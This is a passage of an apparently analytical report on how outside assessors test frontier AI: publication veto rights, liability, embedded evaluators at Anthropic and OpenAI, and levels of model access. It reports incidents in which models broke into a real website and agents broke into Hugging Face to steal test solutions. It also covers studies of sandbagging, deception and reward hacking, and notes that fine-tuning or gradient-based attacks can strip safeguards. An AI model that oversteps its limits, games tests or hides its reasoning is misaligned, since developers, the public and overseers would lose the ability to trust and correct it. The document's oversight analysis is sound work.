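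The 2025 excerpts contain neither the 30-day period nor the limit on OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not restrict it to those grounds. Accuracy is also open to interpretation, because a developer and an assessor can disagree in good faith about whether a true result is misleading.

METR noted in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text, and it noted the same seven months later for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but a communications team looks after the company's reputation, so it seems an odd choice of reviewer if OpenAI only wants to check confidentiality and accuracy.

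OpenAI has even more control over what its own system cards say about an assessor's work. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it publishes excerpts from assessors' reports but makes the final decision on the content. It shows assessors any summary of their findings before publication, and they can object but cannot require a change.

### Ownership and payment

A developer wants to use what an assessor finds, for instance to retrain a classifier, without asking permission each time. The supplier contract therefore has a clause on "Supplier Work Product", which covers what the assessor creates or discovers. The assessor either retains the right to use this work or gets a licence back from OpenAI. An assessor would need a licence only if OpenAI owned the work, so some assessors apparently sign over their results. They may still use the results for research, teaching and academic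 publication, subject to approval, but not commercially. The ban on commercial use matters little to a university but may hurt a company that sells security assessments, because what it learns from one client's model could be valuable to the next client.

The assessor's tests also need protection. SecureBio forbids developers to train models on its tests but does not rely on them to comply. It withholds the answers to its private tests, reports only overall scores, and keeps some tasks secret from everyone outside the organization. If a model did much better on the other tasks than on the secret ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the other tasks had leaked into the model's training data.

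OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free model use from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, and discloses in each public report whether it took funding.

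Paying an assessor regardless of results removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but the assessor may still want the next contract. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An assessor's income would then depend less on the company it was testing, though it would still need that company to give it access. Access is the larger concern for METR, which takes no fee.

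### Liability and termination

In the GPT-2 agreement, OpenAI guaranteed only that it had the rights to the model. Its liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited. A university that let the weights leak could in principle have owed OpenAI for the entire resulting loss, even if the university was funding the research itself. Its lawyers would have had good reason to object to such terms, which may help explain why the negotiations were so extensive.

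Liability matters more now that a model under test can do damage by itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. In one test, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Willison (2026), the security company Irregular asked a model to break into a fictional target in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The environment was online because of a configuration mistake, and the target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, which it treated as part of the exercise.

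A contract between a developer and an assessor can decide which of them ultimately bears the cost of a claim by the website's owner, but it cannot stop the owner from suing either of them. Under the 2019 terms, the assessor would probably have borne that cost, with no limit on the amount. This would be hard to defend where the developer has supplied a dangerous model with lowered safeguards, as some cybersecurity tests require. It would also discourage small assessors from running the tests that most need outside assessors. OpenAI and Irregular have not made public how they divided the liability in this case.

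The 2019 termination clause let either side leave after 30 days' written notice, without giving a reason. A serious breach also ended the agreement if the party at fault did not fix it within 30 days of a written notice. OpenAI could withdraw from a partner it no longer trusted, but the partner might then lose the model halfway through a study. The notice period gave partners some protection, because OpenAI could not cut them off immediately for an unwelcome finding.

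### A serious fault two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 June. On 1 June an assessor finds a way to bypass the safeguards and reliably get detailed help with making a biological weapon.

The 2019 terms allow the assessor to tell the developer at once, but the reporting schedule might not require it to. If the assessor's last four-weekly update was on 25 May, the next is due on 22 June, a week after the launch. In practice, any responsible assessor would call the same day.

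Telling the public takes longer. If the assessor sends the developer a manuscript on 1 June, it can submit the paper to a publisher on 1 July at the earliest, 16 days after the launch. The developer can refuse approval on safety grounds, and it has a good case for as long as the attack works. It would find it much harder to call a short statement unsafe if the statement said only that a serious fault existed. The developer cannot easily punish the assessor, since ending the agreement takes 30 days' notice. Nothing in the summary stops the assessor from warning a government, but a separate non-disclosure agreement like Cornell's might.

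On the 2025 supplier terms, the assessor can tell the developer on 1 June and nobody else without permission. It cannot publish even the short statement, because the finding came from an unreleased model and is confidential. The developer may refuse approval for any reason, or simply not answer before the launch. Nor can the assessor warn another assessor or a government institute on its own initiative. The researcher contract does allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the assessor must then try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning doesn't qualify. (Whether a court would actually punish someone for giving one is a separate matter.)

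The assessor has more freedom to publish once the model launches on 15 June. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors need no approval to publish results they obtain independently on the released model, and the researcher contract has a similar exception. If the developer has not fixed the fault by then, the assessor can repeat the attack on the public version and publish what it finds. But the assessor also has the most reason to keep the details quiet at that point, because the public is now exposed to the fault.

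If the developer has repaired the fault, the repeated attack fails. The assessor still needs approval to publish the original result because it was obtained before release. The public may never learn how close the developer came to releasing a dangerous model, or that the developer's own tests had missed the problem. Under the researcher contract, the assessor could publish this information two years later, unless it was a trade secret.

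Neither text gives the assessor a right to delay the launch or even to receive an answer, so the assessor depends on the developer to act on the warning. The assessor could refuse to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but few readers would know about the refusal unless the developer mentioned it.

### Approval rights as the price of access

If a developer used its approval rights to block a report, outsiders would probably not find out, so critics of these rights don't need to show that it has ever happened. If a developer approved eight favourable reports and blocked two damning ones, the public would see only the favourable ones, and the assessors who wrote the other two could not speak. A developer may not need to refuse approval, because an assessor that expects an argument over a sentence can avoid it by leaving the sentence out.

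The usual reply is that without confidentiality, developers would give outsiders little worth assessing. METR's work on GPT-5 supports this. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used its access to review the model's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

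In that case, the review seems to have done little harm. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the public report: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight. A developer would understandably want to keep such material from its rivals. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies also worry that assessors' staff could take proprietary information to competitors.

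This is a good argument for letting a developer remove secrets from a report, but a much weaker one for letting it veto the report, because a developer can protect its secrets without controlling the conclusions. In 2019 OpenAI gave some partners GPT-2 itself and still accepted that it could refuse publication only on safety grounds. That example isn't decisive, since GPT-2 was worth far less commercially than a current model.

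In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They could redact their non-public information but had no right to approve the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information.

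The pilot also suggests that removing the veto only partly solves the problem, because a publication clause cannot remove the assessor's need for good relations with the companies. METR acknowledged that this need had influenced its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is ordinary good editing, but METR said that the relationship had played a part.

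### Attempts at standard terms

Solaiman and colleagues concluded from the GPT-2 negotiations that there was "no standardizable model sharing approach", yet they published their agreement as a template. They did not explain this conclusion in detail, but the partnerships differed. Cornell wanted to show people text generated by the model, while Middlebury wanted to fine-tune the model on extremist writing. Partners could receive the model, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. Each arrangement carried its own risks, and each institution had to accept the terms.

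Their conclusion still seems too strong. OpenAI put the approved uses in an exhibit that differed from partner to partner, while the summary gives a single set of terms on publication, liability and termination. This is close to a standard contract with a blank for the research plan. Access is hard to standardise because it depends on the test, but a deadline for answering publication requests, or a list of acceptable reasons for refusing them, could be the same for a study of disinformation and a test of biological knowledge.

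Assessors have made the most progress on such terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it follows the standard in every model assessment. It chooses its own methods and controls the text of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions and when its access was insufficient.

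Under these terms, the assessor in the example above could at least publish the fact that it had found a serious fault, and the developer could not object on the grounds that the finding was unfavourable. The terms might not help before the launch, though, because SecureBio's published principles set no deadline for the developer's review.

AEF-1 also commits only the assessors that adopt it, so a developer can choose another assessor or insist on its own contract. OpenAI had both SecureBio and METR test GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio says developers can ask it only to remove confidential information, whereas METR needed approval for its whole post. Either OpenAI agreed to different terms for the same model, or the two organisations describe similar terms very differently. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the contracts are confidential.

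Developers' own efforts have mostly concerned other parts of the process. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described how its member companies approach outside assessments, which it said they use "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests and is meant to inform emerging standards, but better tests do not settle who may publish the results.

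*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues that assessors should maximise transparency by default and give enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. This is hard to reconcile with a contract that makes every output of an unreleased model confidential. Participants in a discussion summarised by UK AISI did not settle what information assessors should share or how flexible a template for their reports should be.

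Developers and assessors therefore still normally negotiate their terms. For its 2026 pilot METR hired a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure and negotiate the agreements, and said the process had no established template. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four organisations for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted the company as saying that norms for such work "have yet to be standardized". One of the four, Apollo, obtained a term much like SecureBio's, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for being able to dictate different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation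 is suing OpenAI.) Some of the terms differ because the four will do different jobs, but that can't justify giving one assessor weaker protection than another against the suppression of its findings.

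## Assessors who work inside the developer

A test before launch examines one model, usually for a few weeks at most. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, often as an agent that writes code and runs experiments on the company's systems. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing them shortly beforehand does not adequately manage the risk. To judge the danger from internal use, an assessor needs to know how the company trains its models, what it lets them do and how it monitors them, and can learn little of this from a copy of the finished model.

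METR started by reviewing several reports that Anthropic had written about its own risks, and published these reviews from October 2025 onward. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of its models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise that report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic still chose which arguments to make in the reports METR reviewed.

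### Four companies in one report

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR made the argument itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Because METR was assessing companies instead of single models, the four companies also gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

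METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy. The companies saw a draft a week before publication. They had no right to approve it, though METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR arranged its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have made it hard to stop.

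Because the private reports came first, companies could correct mistakes and object to disclosures before anything became public. But they could also withdraw silently, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then leave. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined, disliked its private report and withdrew.

Redactions left a similar gap, because METR mentioned them only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Some supporting detail was removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability. This probably made the companies easier to recruit, but it made the report less useful to anyone trying to decide which one to trust.

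METR designed the process to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. An assessor on that schedule doesn't have to report bad news a week before a launch. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### The promise of employee-like access

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR responded by calling for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, because the main question was why the agents had behaved that way, and querying a finished model through an API would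 not answer it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators were to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the promise in full and then attacks it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent assessors.

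### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

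CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of assessors. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may challenge these in public. Those in the third have much the same publication rights, along with employee-like access.

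METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined limits, but METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

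Suppose METR finds that a certain training method makes models more likely to deceive people, and Anthropic removes the description of the method. METR could still publish the finding, say that the description was missing, and argue that Anthropic had removed too much. Anthropic would lose some credibility if it redacted too much. Under an ordinary approval clause, readers might never have seen the report.

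Not all of Anthropic's assessors have these rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and needs approval to publish. That requirement is in tension with SecureBio's standard for model assessments, which gives it control over the text of its public reports, although reviewing a chapter may not count as assessing a model. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

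CNA also carried an earlier Reuters finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

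### A report without most of its evidence

Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work had begun before the September promise. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called it separate from the embedded evaluators, so it did not test the new terms directly. But it showed how redaction can work when an assessor has seen a great deal.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer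 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the limits it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions and say whether they depended on missing evidence. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

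McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument about risk is better than an appeal to commercial secrecy alone, but it is also convenient for Anthropic and would justify hiding almost anything that explains why AI is advancing quickly. Developers will therefore often have the strongest reasons to withhold the most useful evidence on this question.

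Readers also have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Someone else could have reached a different estimate from the same data. A second assessor with the same access would help, because readers could compare two independent judgements even if they never saw the evidence.

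METR's freedom to describe the redactions was still valuable. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems on stricter terms. According to CNA's report on the review, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not have known how much, if anything, was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future assessments.

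### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research laboratory that builds tools for analysing AI agents' behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings) each agreed to a different job. Much of what is known about the terms comes from the assessors' announcements and excerpts thezvi collected.

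Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo divided the question into four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI provides selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, but Mother Jones noted that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

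METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can use checkpoints, monitoring records, and records of the model's attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

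In the six-week pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will work on site and review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. That second stage may matter more, since even an excellent test offers little protection if the company can ignore the result.

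Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but criticising a possible future buyer is still awkward. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it does less to show the public that they are safer.

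### What an employee may tell an assessor

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. Otherwise, Apollo can look for the test in the records it has access to, and publish if they show that it was skipped. If they don't, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to attest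 to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company. But an assessor could address this by stating how strong its evidence was, as journalists and accident investigators do. The rule also puts employees at some risk. If only a handful of approved people know about the skipped test, OpenAI could work out from a request for attestation who talked.

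The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Subject and scale | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Risks from internal agents at four companies; one-month window | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; information on internal use and monitoring | No veto; each company approved disclosure of its own information and could leave silently |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
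| Anthropic, second tier | Not fixed by the tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval; assessors can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration | Effect of AI on the pace of research; about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say so |
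| OpenAI and Apollo | Covert misbehaviour and its detection; six people for four months | Selected models and records; approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation rule |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | After redaction of confidential information |
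| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and results; approved researchers | Nothing on models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### The dispute over independence

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI was following its own safety commitments, the first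 job in Amodei's description of the role.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired also thought the company was retreating. Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he had watched assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. All three had seen the arrangements from the inside, though they may hold a grudge over losing their jobs. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make the remaining staff more careful about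 what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, but neither shows that assessors have access like an employee's. OpenAI could also have worked from the terms Anthropic had published a month earlier and from METR's suggestion of access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

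METR's suggestion is a sensible test because no employee sees everything. Someone studying a training run doesn't need customers' conversations, so Anthropic's exclusion of customer data seems harmless. Its exclusion of model architecture is more questionable, since architecture may affect how a model reasons and whether anyone can monitor that reasoning. OpenAI's short engagements, approved lists of staff and lack of Slack access fall far below the same standard. The critics are right that the agreements provide less than was promised.

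Narrow agreements do have the advantage of defining claims that can be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because they do not make structured claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo's four claims partly address the first problem, since they are specific enough to turn out false. An assessor with broad access and no defined claim may learn more, but readers will find it harder to tell what it has established. The best arrangement would probably combine defined claims with the freedom to investigate anything else the assessor finds.

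Gyges thought that Anthropic's arrangement was not independent either. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also housed some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. He added that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this point, because they answer to a regulator, while METR is there at the company's invitation. Stricter rules on personal ties would be harder to apply, because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked at the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

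### Secrets and rivals

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors. Its staff may learn how each company trains its models, and developers reasonably worry that this knowledge could reach a rival. This differs from the worry about leaked weights that shaped the GPT-2 agreements. Embedded assessors who work on the developer's computers have less need to take files away, but they still remember what they have seen.

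Outsiders could also attack the assessor. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Its protections already included limits on which programs can run on its computers and extra encryption for certain sensitive files.

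These risks justify keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines, as Anthropic's terms largely allow. They are a weaker reason to control whom assessors may interview, since a conversation with an unapproved employee is no more likely to reach a rival than one with an approved employee. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before taking certain jobs. These rules address the fear about rivals more directly. Developers already face a similar risk because their own researchers often move between companies.

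### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In security audits of large organisations, he said, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and learn little about the rest. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped other developers would follow.

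METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question. At that rate, six people working 46 weeks a year could answer roughly ten such questions. Apollo's plan is similar, with six people spending four months on four claims, or about 26 person-weeks per claim. So Krell is right that six people cannot examine everything, but they can examine several important questions properly. It matters a great deal who chooses those questions, because a developer that chooses them knows which parts of the company nobody will look at.

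Much shorter visits force assessors to work less thoroughly. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had three people, who at first got two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

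Money alone won't fix the shortage of assessors. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, yet Barnes said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would save some labour because the next team could rerun them instead of starting from scratch.

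Until there are more assessors, they will probably keep using AI to read material they can't read themselves. Anthropic gave METR free model access for its study of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR used most of it to analyse data. Relying on AI this way seems acceptable for benchmark scores, which people can check, but it would be much riskier in an assessment of whether those same models deceive people.

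## Giving access to a model without handing it over

A contract can forbid an assessor from leaking a model's weights and a developer from training on the assessor's test questions. Technical measures can make both much harder by keeping the weights on the developer's servers and hiding the questions from the developer.

### Lending the tool without the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach. Structured access is controlled use of a model, with limits on who may use it, for what, and how deeply they may inspect it. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file.

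Developers need two kinds of control to give access to a model without handing it over. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer could refuse access to anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy.

An interface gives a developer more choice over how people use a model than withholding part of the release does. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would be offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction. Shevlane suggested that an interface could, for example, let academics study the internal workings of a private model without having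 a copy of it.

### What each depth of access can show

The shallowest form of access is black-box access, in which the assessor sends inputs and sees only the model's outputs. One bad answer proves that a model can misbehave, but good answers prove much less. If an assessor sends 10,000 typical requests and gets no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At a million requests a day, that would mean about 300 harmful replies daily. This limit also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't send typical requests.

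In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also objected that the results depend on what the testers think to ask, and that testers cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it. They added that a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible. An assessor who studied a model's design but never ran it could easily miss how it behaves in use.

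The next step is access to probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and then picks one. Suppose it gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. An assessor would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. With access to the probabilities, the assessor can multiply those of the answer's tokens to find how likely the answer is almost immediately. This only works for an answer the assessor has already written down, and any other wording of the same advice needs its own calculation. Developers have a reason to be cautious about sharing the probabilities, because Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

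A model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell whether a low score means that the model could not do the task, refused to, or underperformed on purpose. METR used GPT-5's reasoning this way. But the reasoning may be misleading. Casper and colleagues cited evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions often do not match how the models made those decisions.

Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost completely. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can therefore estimate what a thief could get out of stolen weights. The assessor doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers, as OpenAI did for customers of GPT-3.5.

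An even deeper level of access includes the model's internal activations and its gradients. Gradients indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. They make attacks much more efficient, because a program can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would be unlikely to find them.

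Activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An assessor with access only to outputs can look for a pattern across many conversations. With activations, the assessor can train a classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model is probably not adapting its answers to the user's politics, though the classifiers may just be too weak. A successful classifier is less informative, since a model may represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

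Access to training data can help an assessor explain a model's behavior by showing which dangerous subjects the data covered, whether it included test questions, and where a bias came from. Casper and colleagues group this with access to code, documentation and internal test results as "outside-the-box" access. It is separate from the scale of access to the model itself, because an assessor could read the training data without running the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish several levels of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the whole dataset.

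### Levels of access and their risks

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each combining a depth of model access with an amount of background information. AL1 provides outputs and minimal information, AL2 some internals and substantial information, and AL3 full internals and comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for much larger jumps or when the release depends on the result. But a developer has to judge how big the jump is before granting the access that would help measure it.

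People also use the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an assessor's own data as "grey-box" (partial) access, while Casper and colleagues put it a level deeper. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but moves the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means logs and prompts without any internals. Readers of a report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore learn little about what the testers could do.

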